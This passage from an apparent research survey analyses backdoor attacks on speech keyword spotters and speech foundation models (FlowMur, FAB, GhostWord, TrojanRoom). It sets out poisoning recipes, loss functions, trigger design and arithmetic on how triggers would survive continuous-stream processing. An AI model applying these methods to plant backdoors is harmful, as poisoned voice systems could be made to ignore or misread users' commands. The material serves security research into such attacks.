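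The way the program computes features may add to the problem. Each frame covers 128 milliseconds, which is longer than the 0.1-second trigger, and the features keep little information about the order of sounds within a frame. This hardly affects a steady whistle, but it limits how much an optimised trigger can gain from changing over time. This is a guess, and repeating the test with 25-millisecond frames would check it.

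The whistle may also have been louder than the optimised trigger, which could explain part of the result. Extra loudness would help the whistle at every length, but it might let the whistle outperform the optimised trigger only at the lengths where that trigger is weakest.

Shi and colleagues' trigger was also 0.1 seconds long and succeeded at least 98.96% of the time at random offsets, but the two attacks differ in several ways.

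| | Shi and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network used to optimise the trigger | The victim's own, during training | A surrogate with fixed weights |
| Clips that contain the trigger in training | Clips of any word, with the target as the correct answer | Clips of the target word only |
| Offsets in training | Redrawn for each clip in every epoch | One per poisoned clip |
| Penalty for speech overlap | Yes | No |
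| Share of training clips poisoned | 10% | About 7% |

The shares are too close to explain much. FlowMur also doesn't leave large gaps between offsets. If 1,600 clips each contain a 0.1-second trigger at a random position, the offsets are about 0.6 milliseconds apart on average, far less than the 32 milliseconds between frames.

The clips that contain the trigger probably matter more. Shi and colleagues trained their network on the kind of example the attacker would use later, recordings of other words with the trigger added, labelled as the target. FlowMur's victim never trains on such examples. Its network has to learn from recordings of "stop" that the trigger indicates "stop", and then classify a recording of "left" as "stop" even though the spoken word is evidence against that label. A short trigger provides less evidence to outweigh the word.

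Joint training is the other strong candidate explanation, because the victim's network could adapt to the short sound while the sound was still changing. An experiment could separate the two explanations by optimising a 0.1-second trigger on a surrogate as before, but adding it to clips of other words and changing their labels. If success rose to around 99%, the unchanged labels would have been the main obstacle. If it stayed low, the attacker would probably need access to the victim's training to make such a short trigger work.

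### Through a loudspeaker

To help the trigger work in a real room, Lan and colleagues added recordings of everyday noise to the clips while optimising the trigger, and again to the poisoned clips. They then played poisoned test clips from an iPhone and recorded them with a MacBook one metre away.

| Place and background noise | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab room, about 38 dB | Speech Commands | 94.81% | 82.67% |
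| Lab room, about 38 dB | Football keywords | 88.04% | 80.48% |
| Restaurant, about 50 dB | Speech Commands | 72.69% | 63.56% |
| Restaurant, about 50 dB | Football keywords | 69.86% | 60.69% |

The restaurant noise also affected ordinary clips, more than a quarter of which the model misclassified. Adding noise during preparation improved both the attack success rate and clean accuracy, by 8.06 and 7.41 points in one of the one-metre tests. The attack succeeded less often at greater distances, in tests of up to four metres. Using a Dell laptop as the microphone or the loudspeaker changed the results by a few points at most.

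This experiment does not test uncontrolled timing. The trigger was already in each clip when the iPhone played it, so the recording could only shift the word and the trigger together.

### With people speaking

The second physical experiment used live speech. Six people sat in front of the MacBook in the lab room and said each Speech Commands word ten times without the trigger and ten times while the iPhone played the trigger from a metre away. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every participant, and clean accuracy was above 90%.

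Lan and colleagues also repeated the attack with the trigger at different volumes.

| Trigger volume | 45 dB | 50 dB | 55 dB | 60 dB | 65 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 57.96% | 79.63% | 81.48% | 92.96% | 94.07% |

All five percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 540, the total if six people each said nine non-target words ten times. At the default 55 decibels, the attack therefore seems to have worked in 440 of 540 attempts.

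The default volume for speech was also 55 decibels, so the trigger was about as loud as the person speaking. In the poisoned clips, it was 30 decibels quieter than the speech. Most people in the listening test judged clips with this 30-decibel difference to be clean, a result that applies to someone checking the dataset. A person in the room would hear half a second of noise at the volume of normal conversation.

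Even at this volume, the success rate was well below the 99.83% on prepared clips. Room echoes are a likely reason, because FlowMur prepares the trigger for background noise but not for echoes. Simulating echoes had made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' live tests.

The live test gives only partial evidence about timing, because Lan and colleagues don't report when the trigger started relative to the word, whether it played once or repeatedly, or how they cut the recordings into clips. If it played once per word, the timing must have varied, because people can't reliably start a word within a twentieth of a second of a planned moment. An error of that size was enough to defeat the fixed birdsong. A half-second trigger evidently tolerates the variation that occurs when a participant and an experimenter try to make their sounds coincide. An attacker who can't see or hear the victim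 would face a wider range of offsets, including some where the clip cuts off part of the trigger.

The volume results suggest that timing caused few of the failures, at least within the range of timings that occurred. At 65 decibels, only 32 of the 540 attempts failed for any reason, so if the timing was similar at each volume, most of the 100 failures at 55 decibels happened because the trigger was too quiet. Recording the offset of each attempt would show whether the remaining failures were concentrated at particular positions.

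## Sirens and barks at any starting point: a backdoor in speech foundation models

FlowMur's attacker relies on the victim's model resembling the surrogate. But many developers download a large general-purpose speech model and adapt it rather than train one from scratch, so an attacker can tamper with the weights before the victim's project begins. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) presents an attack of this kind called FAB. Its triggers are ordinary recordings of a siren, a barking dog, a flute and an oboe, and they can start at any point in the audio. They make the victim's model fail, but the attacker doesn't choose what it outputs.

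### What a speech foundation model is

A speech foundation model turns audio into vectors, which are lists of numbers useful for many tasks. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained the base version of one such model on 960 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. Its convolutional layers convert the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Twelve transformer layers then refine these vectors, and each layer can use information from all the vectors to refine each one.

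Hsu and colleagues had no transcripts, so they made labels by sorting the frames into groups of similar sounds with a clustering algorithm. They then hid stretches of the audio and trained the model to predict which group each hidden frame belonged to. To do this well, the model has to learn how speech sounds follow one another.

In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a similar model on a harder exercise. In a fifth of the recordings, they mixed in a piece of other audio at a random point, and the model still had to predict the groups for the original speech. The base versions of HuBERT and WavLM each have about 95 million weights.

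### How a keyword spotter inherits the backdoor

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, a set of standard tests for speech foundation models, give a simple recipe for building a keyword spotter on top of one. The developer keeps the foundation model's weights fixed, takes a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, averages the result over all frames, and trains a single linear layer to choose between ten keywords, "unknown" and silence. If o(l, t) is the output of layer l at frame t, the calculation is

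h = (1/T) Σₜ Σₗ a(l) o(l, t), scores = W h + b

The developer trains only the layer weights a(l), the matrix W and the list b. The foundation model does nearly all of the word recognition. When Yang and colleagues attached the same kind of linear layer to ordinary filter-bank features, its accuracy was 8.63%, about the same as guessing among 12 classes. With HuBERT, its accuracy was 96.30%.

Suppose an attacker has altered the foundation model so that a siren makes its output nearly the same for every recording. Then h is nearly the same too, and the keyword spotter gives the same answer whether the person says "left" or "stop". Training W and b on clean clips can't fix this, because the information that distinguishes the two words is no longer in h.

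A model with 95 million weights is far too large for the always-on chip in a phone, so this threat mainly concerns keyword spotters on larger hardware. Researchers do build such systems. *MT-HuBERT* (2025), for example, uses models of this family to learn new keywords from a few examples. For small devices, a developer can instead train a compact model to imitate a large one, as Gok, Buyuksolak and colleagues (2025) did in *Enhancing Few-shot Keyword Spotting Performance through Pre-Trained Self-supervised Speech Models*. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) also uses the large model only to teach a small wake-word detector. The small model would probably not inherit a siren backdoor if its training clips contained no sirens, because it would have no examples of the large model's response to them. Yun and colleagues did not test this.

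### One vector for every recording

The idea of forcing inputs to a fixed vector comes from text models. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, trained a language model to produce a chosen vector whenever a trigger word appeared, so that any classifier built on it would treat all such texts alike. FAB applies this to sound by minimising

κ · L_trigger + L_clean

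The first loss measures the angle between a fixed vector v of all ones and the model's internal representation of a recording that contains the trigger. It is smallest when the two point in the same direction. The attacker inserts the trigger at a random offset in each recording, so the model has to produce v wherever the trigger begins. The constant κ sets the weight of this loss relative to the second.

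The second loss keeps the model useful when there is no trigger. The attacker would ideally continue HuBERT's original training, but its publishers may not release the sound groups or the parts of the network that predict them. Yun and colleagues recreate the groups by running the untouched model on about 115 hours of other audiobook recordings and clustering its outputs. They then train the model to predict these groups for hidden frames, as in the original training. One pass through the recordings is enough to plant the backdoor.

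This second loss seems to be an important improvement on the text attack, which instead keeps clean outputs close to the original model's. Yun and colleagues adapted the text attack to HuBERT and compared it with FAB on transcription, using the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. FAB raised the rate from 11.4% on clean speech to 98.4% with the siren. The adapted text attack reached only 59.4% with the siren and was worse on clean speech, at 14.2%.

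The attacker also has to decide which layer to force towards v. The choice has a large effect on keyword spotting:

| Layer forced towards v | Keyword accuracy with the siren | Word error rate with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 94.4% | 14.3% |
| Transformer layer 1 | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| Layer 2 | 30.6% | 98.2% |
| Layer 3 | 93.3% | 14.0% |
| Layer 4 | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| Layer 5 | 67.6% | 93.9% |
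| Layer 6 | 61.9% | 96.7% |
| Layer 12 (last) | 75.1% | 96.2% |

Attacking the last layer ruins transcription, but the keyword spotter still recognizes three quarters of the keywords correctly. The transcription model uses only the last layer's output, while the keyword spotter combines all layers and can still use the earlier ones. Yun and colleagues therefore chose to attack layer 4, whose output feeds every later layer.

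The failure at layer 3 is odd, since the attack works well on the layers on either side, and nothing about the architecture suggests a reason. One training run may have gone badly, in which case the other figures might also change if someone repeated the experiment.

### Damage without a target

Unlike the earlier attacks, FAB can't force a chosen output, because the attacker releases the foundation model without knowing what anyone will build on it. Developers may use it to classify keywords or speakers, for example. Even if every recording with a siren gets the same label, the attacker doesn't know in advance which label that will be.

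FAB therefore has no attack success rate in the sense used for Shi and colleagues or for FlowMur. The nearest equivalent is the keyword spotter's error rate when the siren plays, 72.0% for HuBERT, but an error is easier to cause than a particular wrong answer. A targeted trigger that forced every clip to "stop" would reduce accuracy on these 12 classes further, to about 8%, and would let the attacker choose the output, which FAB does not.

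FAB could stop a voice assistant from responding or make it carry out the wrong command. An attacker with access to the finished product could play the siren and find out which command it tends to produce. Shen and colleagues plant several triggers with different vectors, hoping that one will map to a useful class, but Yun and colleagues don't try this with sound.

Attackers have planted targeted backdoors in foundation models when they had a particular task in mind. In *BadEncoder* (2021), an image classifier inherited a backdoor that worked 99.73% of the time. In speech, *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that steered systems built on the foundation model wav2vec 2.0 with a success rate above 93% and didn't require knowing the task in advance. But the attack computes a separate trigger for each recording, so the attacker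 would need to know what the victim was going to say.

### Results on nine tasks

Yun and colleagues built systems for nine tasks on both the original and the backdoored HuBERT. The last two columns show the effect of the backdoor, and the two before them show how much the siren disturbs an ordinary model.

| Task and measure | Original, no siren | Original, siren | Backdoored, no siren | Backdoored, siren |
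|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising individual speech sounds, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Intent of a command, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
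| Identifying the speaker, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Checking whether two voices match, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Working out who spoke when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

The siren lowers the original keyword spotter's score by only 2.4 points, so the fall to 28.0% is due to the backdoor. With WavLM, the backdoored keyword spotter scored 93.9% without the siren and 25.0% with it. WavLM's training to follow one voice through added sound evidently did not protect it.

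On clean speech, the backdoored models were slightly worse at keyword spotting than the originals. Chen and colleagues report 96.79% for the unmodified WavLM with the same recipe, almost three points above the backdoored version. A developer who compared the downloaded model with the published figure might notice the gap but could easily attribute it to a difference in training.

The other sounds worked about as well as the siren. Keyword accuracy fell to 18.6% with the flute, 27.2% with the oboe and 25.1% with the bark. A flute note is fairly steady and a bark is abrupt, so the attack doesn't seem to depend on a particular kind of sound.

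### Does it work at every offset?

The test recordings contained the trigger at random offsets, so these results are averages over position. Yun and colleagues don't report results for individual offsets or compare random placement with a fixed position.

The keyword results are weaker evidence than those of earlier attacks that the trigger works at every starting point. Suppose the siren makes the spotter guess at random on some clips and has no effect on the rest. An accuracy of 28.0% would then mean that the siren has no effect on about 23% of clips, and it could start in the same part of the range of starting points in all of them.

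The length of the trigger matters too, but Yun and colleagues don't test it separately. They make it a fixed proportion of each recording and don't report the proportion. If the siren fills most of a one-second keyword clip, the test is weak evidence about position. If it fills only a small part, it is much shorter than in the longer audiobook recordings used to plant the backdoor. That could explain why the siren did less damage to keyword spotting than to intent recognition, which uses the same kind of linear layer on longer commands.

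The researchers varied the siren's loudness both when planting the backdoor and when using it. Each table cell gives the HuBERT-based model's keyword accuracy. The siren is quietest at 20 decibels.

| Siren during use | Original model | Backdoor planted at 10 dB | Planted at 15 dB | Planted at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| 20 dB | 95.4% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 47.4% |
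| 15 dB | 95.1% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 40.5% |
| 10 dB | 93.3% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 41.5% |

At 20 decibels, the model still recognized nearly half of the keywords correctly. Planting the backdoor with an equally quiet siren didn't make the attack on keyword spotting more effective and only reduced accuracy on clean audio. It did make the attack on transcription more effective, raising the word error rate with the quiet siren from 53.7% to 93.4%.

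An everyday sound used as a trigger could expose the backdoor whenever it occurs. To avoid this, Yun and colleagues also planted a trigger made of a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% with the two sounds in that order, 12.5% in the reverse order, 11.9% with the beep alone and 14.9% with the bark alone. The model can therefore learn the order of sounds within a trigger, even though the trigger can occur anywhere in the recording.

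### Two loudspeakers and a microphone

The physical test covered only transcription. Yun and colleagues played 204 recorded sentences through a loudspeaker one metre from a MacBook microphone. In one version, the siren was mixed into the recording and played through the same loudspeaker. In the other, a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone played the siren. The siren lasted one second and sounded about as loud as the speech.

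| Condition | Original model, word error rate | Backdoored model, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, no siren | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| Digital, siren | 13.77% | 99.88% |
| Played aloud, no siren | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Played aloud, siren from the same loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% |
| Played aloud, siren from a second loudspeaker | 24.84% | 82.74% |

Playing the siren separately made no real difference. This test is closer to an actual attack than FlowMur's test with recorded clips, but the speech was also a recording, and Yun and colleagues don't say how much the siren's starting time varied between trials. Some of the errors came from the siren itself, which raised even the original model's error rate to about 25%.

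A one-second siren covers only part of a typical audiobook sentence, yet the model got more than 80% of the words wrong, so the siren must also affect frames where it isn't playing. This is possible because the transformer layers let every frame draw on every other frame.

### Why ordinary sounds were enough

Lan and colleagues' whistle was also an ordinary recording inserted at random offsets, but it succeeded on less than 60% of clips. FAB's attacker has a large advantage because changing the weights directly can make the model respond to almost any sound. The task is also easier, because the siren only has to destroy information, not make the model choose a particular word over the one spoken.

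The architecture probably helps as well. HuBERT and WavLM apply the same weights to every frame, and the keyword spotter averages over frames instead of flattening them. WavLM's transformer decides how much frame i draws on frame j using

a(i, j) ∝ exp( q(i) · k(j) / √d + r(i − j) )

where q(i) and k(j) are vectors computed from the two frames, d is their length, and r is a correction that depends on the distance between them. If the whole recording moves later by ten frames, i − j stays the same.

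These models can still pick up position from the edges of a clip, as the image networks of Kayhan and van Gemert did from the edges of an image. Before its transformer layers, WavLM adds position information with a filter 128 frames wide, or about 2.5 seconds. In a one-second clip, the filter extends past both ends wherever it is centred, so its output could in principle indicate where each frame lies. A siren planted at one fixed offset during training might therefore fail at other offsets in a short clip, even in these models.

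A backdoor that steers the output seems harder to pass on. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that feeds the output of WavLM Large through a connecting network into a language model. Their trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click at a random position. When they trained all the parts on poisoned data, the click made the system report the speaker's emotion as "angry" 93.7% of the time. They then kept the poisoned WavLM fixed and trained the other parts on clean data. The emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time, but the backdoors for transcription, gender and age failed.

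In these attacks the click changes WavLM's output, but most of the information about the speech may remain. Clean training can then adjust the later parts to rely on that information despite the change. FAB removes the information, and the later parts can't restore it. Extensive retraining of the foundation model weakened FAB in transcription, but the SUPERB recipe for keyword spotting doesn't update that model's weights.

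Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because one recording can plausibly express several emotions, so clean training doesn't strongly contradict the false label. By contrast, a recording of "left" can't plausibly be labelled "stop". If they are right, a keyword spotter trained on clean clips would probably lose an inherited backdoor that made it output a particular word, but keep one that only stopped it from recognising words.

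## From one-second clips to a continuous stream

Almost all the success rates so far come from separate recordings that the model classified once each. Shi and colleagues say their attack targets streaming audio, but in their main test they add the trigger at random offsets in one-second clips, always keeping the whole trigger inside the clip. The live-speech tests are closer to real use, but the speakers said one command at a time. When Koffas and colleagues played their ultrasonic tone to a phone, the app processed one-second recordings.

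On a device that listens continuously, the model classifies the same trigger repeatedly as the window moves past it, and some of those windows contain only part of the trigger. A second program then averages the scores to decide whether a command was spoken. None of the backdoor studies described so far ran a keyword spotter over continuous audio and counted both the activations and the false alarms per hour, though a less prominent study may have.

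The next five subsections use simple arithmetic to roughly estimate what such a test would find. The estimates are based on clip results and the settings of ordinary keyword spotters, not on measurements of a backdoor on a continuous stream.

### How many windows contain the trigger

Reuter, Rollwage and Meyer (2023), in *Multilingual Query-by-Example Keyword Spotting with Metric Learning and Phoneme-to-Embedding Mapping*, run their keyword spotter with a one-second window and a 0.1-second hop. Let W be the length of the window, h the hop and l the length of the trigger, all in seconds. A trigger that starts at time a lies wholly inside a window if the window starts between a + l − W and a. That range is W − l seconds long and a new window starts every h seconds, so

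windows with the whole trigger ≈ (W − l) / h

The edge of the window cuts the trigger if the window starts or ends while the trigger is playing. Each of these cases covers a range of l seconds, so

windows with part of the trigger ≈ 2l / h

| Trigger length | Windows with the whole trigger | Windows with part of it | Share with the whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | about 9 | about 2 | 82% |
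| 0.2 s | about 8 | about 4 | 67% |
| 0.5 s | about 5 | about 10 | 33% |
| 0.8 s | about 2 | about 16 | 11% |
| 1 s | 0 or 1 | about 20 | almost none |

Longer triggers work better in one-second clips. FlowMur's half-second trigger succeeded nearly every time, while its 0.1-second version did worse than a whistle used as a trigger. But on a continuous stream, the model's one-second window cuts off part of the half-second trigger twice as often as it captures the whole trigger. A one-second trigger, the strongest setting in the ultrasonic study, almost never fits entirely within the window.

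### When the window cuts the trigger

The harm done by cutting depends on how much of the trigger the model needs. If a fraction q of it is enough, the number of windows that can activate the backdoor is about

[W + (1 − 2q) l] / h

When q = 1, this reduces to the first formula. When q = ½, the trigger's length cancels out, so every trigger gets about ten windows. Long triggers are therefore at a disadvantage only if the model needs more than half of the trigger.

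A steady tone should survive cutting best, because half of a half-second tone is a quarter-second tone, and the ultrasonic pulses of that length worked well. A sound with a definite structure may not survive. The trigger that Yun and colleagues made from a beep followed by a bark had no effect when they played only the beep, so a window that ended before the bark would not activate the backdoor. It is unclear whether an optimised trigger would survive. FlowMur's shorter triggers did worse, but Lan and colleagues optimised a new sound for each length instead of cutting up a longer one.

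An attacker can prepare for this by poisoning clips with truncated triggers, and Zhang and colleagues do something similar. They require the backdoor to work even when a recording contains only part of the trigger. For each poisoned clip, they "roll" the trigger by a random amount, so that whatever passes the end reappears at the beginning, then cut it to the length of the recording and mix it in. During the attack, they play the trigger in a continuous loop, so any window contains a section much like those in the training clips.

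The inaudible trigger still works fairly well in noise. With white noise at 55 decibels, the jointly trained version succeeded in 63% to 67% of attempts on live speech, depending on the speaker and the distance. Participants again read single words, so these results don't show what a loop would do over an hour.

If the loop works even when nobody is speaking, the score for the target class stays high for as long as the loop plays. Reuter and colleagues suppress further output for one second after each detection, so their program would report the target about once a second. TensorFlow's example code waits for the label to change before reporting another detection, and Kim and colleagues wait for the score to fall, so the loop would produce only one command under either rule.

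### What smoothing requires

Suppose the target class scores 1 in every window where the trigger works and 0 in all others, and the device averages the last five scores. The average then peaks at 0.2 if the trigger works in only one window, and at 1 if it works in five in a row. To reach the threshold of 0.70 in TensorFlow's sample settings, the trigger has to work in at least four of the five windows.

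A 0.1-second trigger that works wherever it fits would fit entirely within about nine windows and pass easily, and the device would respond 0.3 to 0.4 seconds after the sound ends. A half-second trigger fits within about five, which is barely enough. A 0.8-second trigger fits within about two and fails, unless some of the windows that contain only part of it also count.

The same condition can be written in terms of offsets. Let r be the width of an unbroken range of offsets in which the trigger works, L the number of scores in the average and θ the threshold. The trigger works in about r/h successive windows and needs θL of them, so

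r ≥ θ · L · h

The averaging time is L · h. If it is half a second and the threshold is 0.70, the trigger has to work over a range of about 0.35 seconds, whatever the hop.

This is a much weaker requirement than position-independence. A 0.1-second trigger has 0.9 seconds of possible offsets, and it passes every time if it works in one unbroken stretch covering 45% of them. A trigger that works at 60% of offsets, scattered evenly, always fails because its average never rises above 0.6. Most clip experiments report the average success rate over random offsets, which would be higher for the second trigger even though only the first passes.

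Actual products smooth scores in different ways. *Max-Pooling Loss Training of Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Sun, Raju and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector for the wake word "Alexa" that averages scores over 30 frames, or 0.3 seconds, and then locks out further detections for 0.4 seconds. Training uses only the highest-scoring frame of each "Alexa", so the network learns to respond when it is most certain, usually near the end, rather than throughout the word. If the real wake word produces only a short peak, the threshold on the average has to be low enough to detect it, and a short response to a trigger may then pass too.

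*End-to-End Streaming Keyword Spotting* (Alvarez and Park, 2018) compares two Google designs that would probably respond very differently to a trigger. The older one scores each of the sounds that make up "Ok Google" separately, averages each score over 100 frames and multiplies the averages. Raising the score of just one sound would leave the product low, so a trigger would have to make the network output all the sounds of the phrase, which no backdoor described here attempts. In the newer design, the network learns to combine evidence over time instead of using a fixed averaging step, and it is trained to give a high score only at the end of the phrase. An attacker might therefore only need to teach it to produce one brief peak in response to the trigger.

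### A fixed-offset trigger in a moving window

Each time the window moves forward by one hop, the trigger's offset falls by the same amount. If a birdsong starts 2.37 seconds into a stream and windows start every tenth of a second, the first window that contains all of it has it at 0.87 seconds, the next at 0.77, and so on down to 0.07. If the attacker trained the model with the birdsong at 0.05 seconds, the last of these windows has it within 0.02 seconds of that position, even though nobody timed the playback.

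If the trigger works up to d seconds on either side of its training offset, the chance that some window falls in this range is

min(1, 2d / h)

provided the whole range lies within the window. The exact width of the birdsong's range is unknown, so the table assumes that d is 0.025 seconds.

| How the device cuts the audio | Chance that at least one window activates the backdoor | Highest average over 0.5 s |
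|---|---|---|
| One clip per utterance, at a random offset | about 6% | no averaging |
| A window every 0.1 s | 50% | 0.2 |
| A window every 0.02 s | 100% | about 0.1 |

The birdsong could therefore work every time on a device with a short hop and no smoothing, but never on the same device with smoothing. A trigger that fails after a small shift in a clip may still work on a stream, depending on the hop, the tolerance and the averaging time. Papers on backdoors usually report none of these.

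In the poisoned clips, the spoken word followed the birdsong at a fairly regular interval, because most words in Speech Commands are near the middle of the clip. On a stream, a window may contain the birdsong at its training offset but have the word much earlier, much later or not at all. The network may or may not have learned to ignore this difference.

If a device cuts out one clip per utterance, the model processes the trigger only once. Clip experiments are a good model of such a device as long as the random offsets in the test resemble those the cutting program produces and each clip contains the whole trigger. In a cascade like Google's, a small first-stage detector passes audio to the larger model only when it detects a keyword. A backdoor in the larger model therefore has no effect unless the first stage detects a keyword that someone said or the attacker fools that stage as well.

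### Replacing a command or adding one

In a clip test, the model gives one answer, so "stop" replaces "left", but on a stream the device can report both. Suppose "left" lasts half a second and the model recognises it whenever the whole word is in the window, which is true of about five windows. If a 0.1-second trigger falls within the word, all five also contain the trigger. If the trigger ends 0.3 seconds after the word, the first three contain "left" without the whole trigger, and the model will probably answer "left" in them.

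With the smoothing described above, three windows give "left" an average of 0.6, which is too low, so the device reports only "stop". If the trigger ends 0.4 seconds after the word, "left" gets four windows and the device carries it out. "Stop" follows, unless the rest period suppresses it. When the trigger comes well before the word, "stop" comes first, and the rest period may suppress the real command, "left", instead.

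The safest place for the trigger is therefore on top of the word, where the speech is most likely to drown it out. Extra windows don't help with this because the trigger and the word move through the window together, so a loud vowel that covers the trigger in one window covers it in all of them. But a failure caused by the offset may disappear at the next hop. So Shi and colleagues' success rate of about 93% for triggers inside speech may be a better guide to how often a trigger would override commands on a stream than their results of 99% and above.

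The trigger may have a little more room than this example suggests, because a model may recognise a word in fewer than five windows. Reuter and colleagues train on clips with the word in the middle, shifted by at most 0.05 seconds either way, and they infer that the model learns to rely mainly on the middle of the window. Their network averages its features over time before the last layer. If they are right, this pooling does not always remove sensitivity to position, and a pooled network can still rely more on the part of the window where the training words always appeared.

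### Models that keep a running memory

With a 0.02-second hop, each window shares 98% of its audio with the previous one, so classifying it from scratch repeats most of the computation. Rybakov and colleagues avoid this by giving each layer a buffer. When a new frame arrives, the program adds it to the first buffer and drops the oldest frame. It then computes the convolution for the new frame only and puts the result into a second buffer, which the dense layer uses to calculate the scores. On a Pixel 4 phone, their convolutional network takes 15 milliseconds to process a full second of speech, but only 1.5 milliseconds to update its output with a new frame.

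In a network like this, the offset still has a meaning because the dense layer has separate weights for each place in the second buffer. A trigger enters at one end and moves one place per frame, just as it would with a window that had a hop of 0.02 seconds. A fixed-offset trigger therefore passes very close to its training position. The main difference from a clip is that the middle of a stream has no edge nearby. If a backdoor had learned something like "birdsong near the start" from the effects of the clip's edge, it would lose that cue.

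A recurrent network has no such buffer. It keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates with each frame:

state(t) = F(state(t − 1), frame(t))

If the program never resets the state, there is no start of the window from which to measure τ. The trigger's effect then depends on how long ago it played and which sounds came before and after it. Clip tests can't show this because the state is blank at the start of each clip, so a trigger at 0.1 seconds always follows exactly 0.1 seconds of sound, while on a stream it may follow hours of sound.

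Recurrent networks recognize even ordinary words less accurately when they run without resetting their state. To recover the lost accuracy, Rybakov and colleagues retrained them with the state carried over from one training clip to another. A retrained GRU, a type of recurrent network, scored 96.3%, compared with 97.2% for the version that resets its state for each clip.

A victim who trained on poisoned data in this way might weaken the backdoor without knowing it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The clip after a poisoned one would begin with a state that still contained traces of the trigger, but it would usually have its own correct label. The network would then learn to drop the trigger's influence as soon as a new word began. The trigger could still affect a word spoken at the same time, but probably not one spoken a second later.

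Alvarez and Park's newer design lies between the two. Each layer stores a fixed number of its past results, eight in the first four layers and 32 in the last three. Together, these let the output depend on sound from up to 121 steps ago, or about 2.4 seconds at 20 milliseconds per step. Alvarez and Park prefer this to a recurrent network, which they think an unlimited past may harm. An earlier recurrent system also needed extra logic to reset its state every few seconds. Such resets would bring back a kind of offset, the time since the last reset.

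*PBSM* (2022) describes an attack that raises the pitch of a recording and hides a short loud sound in it. Like the ultrasonic and natural-sound studies, it reports that LSTM layers make keyword spotters more resistant to backdoors. This resistance concerns how easily a recurrent network learns a trigger, not how long it would retain one on a stream.

Some of the recurrent networks in backdoor studies couldn't run with a continuous state. One of the three keyword spotters that Zhang and colleagues attacked is bidirectional. It processes the audio both forwards and backwards, so it needs the whole clip before it can answer. Rybakov and colleagues could not convert their most accurate model, which scored 98.0%, to streaming for the same reason. To use such a network on a stream, a device has to rerun it on every window with a fresh state, so the offset matters as it does in a clip.

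### A trigger whose position selects the word

The attacks so far aim for the same output wherever the trigger falls. A model that transcribes sentences produces words in order, so an attacker can use the trigger's position to choose which word to change. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) builds a backdoor of this kind.

An attacker makes several noise patterns, each about 0.4 seconds long, and pairs each with a target word. To poison a recording, the attacker picks a random word in it and uses alignment software to find when it is spoken. The attacker then lays the noise over that word, at least 22 decibels quieter than the speech, and replaces only that word in the transcript with the target word. After training on these recordings, the model should write "allowed" when the noise for "allowed" plays over "denied", and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Across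 four models and two languages, this worked 89.3% of the time on average.

A trigger that comes half a second early should then still activate the backdoor, but affect the wrong word. Nafez and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the target word appears in the intended place, so their success rate measures timing as well as activation.

They also ran what they call a streaming test, which is the closest of any in these studies to continuous listening. Someone read 50 sentences aloud in a single session. A voice activity detector divided the incoming sound at natural pauses, once at least three seconds of speech had built up. A program then checked each piece for the word the attacker wanted to change, inserted the trigger over it and passed the piece on to the transcription model. The attack succeeded 84.1% of the time on the model MMS and 90.0% on Whisper Medium. (The first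 figure isn't a whole number of successes out of 50, so they may have averaged several runs.)

The speech was continuous, but the model still received it in separate pieces and processed each one once. The test used no overlapping windows or smoothing and did not count false alarms. The attacker also controlled the audio between the microphone and the model, which removes the problem of timing. Someone with that much access to a keyword spotter could insert a recording of the command instead of a trigger.

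Nafez and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a loudspeaker has a harder task, because the attacker cannot predict when someone will say a particular word. Their over-the-air test had success rates of 82.5% and 89.2% at 1.5 metres, but they played the speech from a loudspeaker and timed the trigger to match it. The small drop therefore reflects the effect of the room and equipment, not uncertain timing.

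### An echo in place of an added sound

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, avoid the problem of timing by using the room itself as the trigger. Sound reaches a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, so every room adds its own pattern of echoes. Engineers describe this pattern with an impulse response, which is what the microphone would record after a single sharp click. If e is the impulse response and x the speech, the microphone receives

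x′(i) = Σⱼ e(j) x(i − j)

Each sample of speech produces its own echoes. If the person speaks later, the echoes also come later, so there is no separate offset τ to get wrong.

The TrojanRoom attack uses a room's echo as part of the trigger, so it needs no loudspeaker. The attacker collects rough information about the target room, such as its size and wall materials, and uses a neural network to generate likely impulse responses for it. The attacker applies these to some of the training clips, changes their labels, and later speaks in the room. Other people's speech echoes there too, so Chen and colleagues poison only one word from outside the normal set of commands. The backdoor is meant to activate when someone says that word with that echo.

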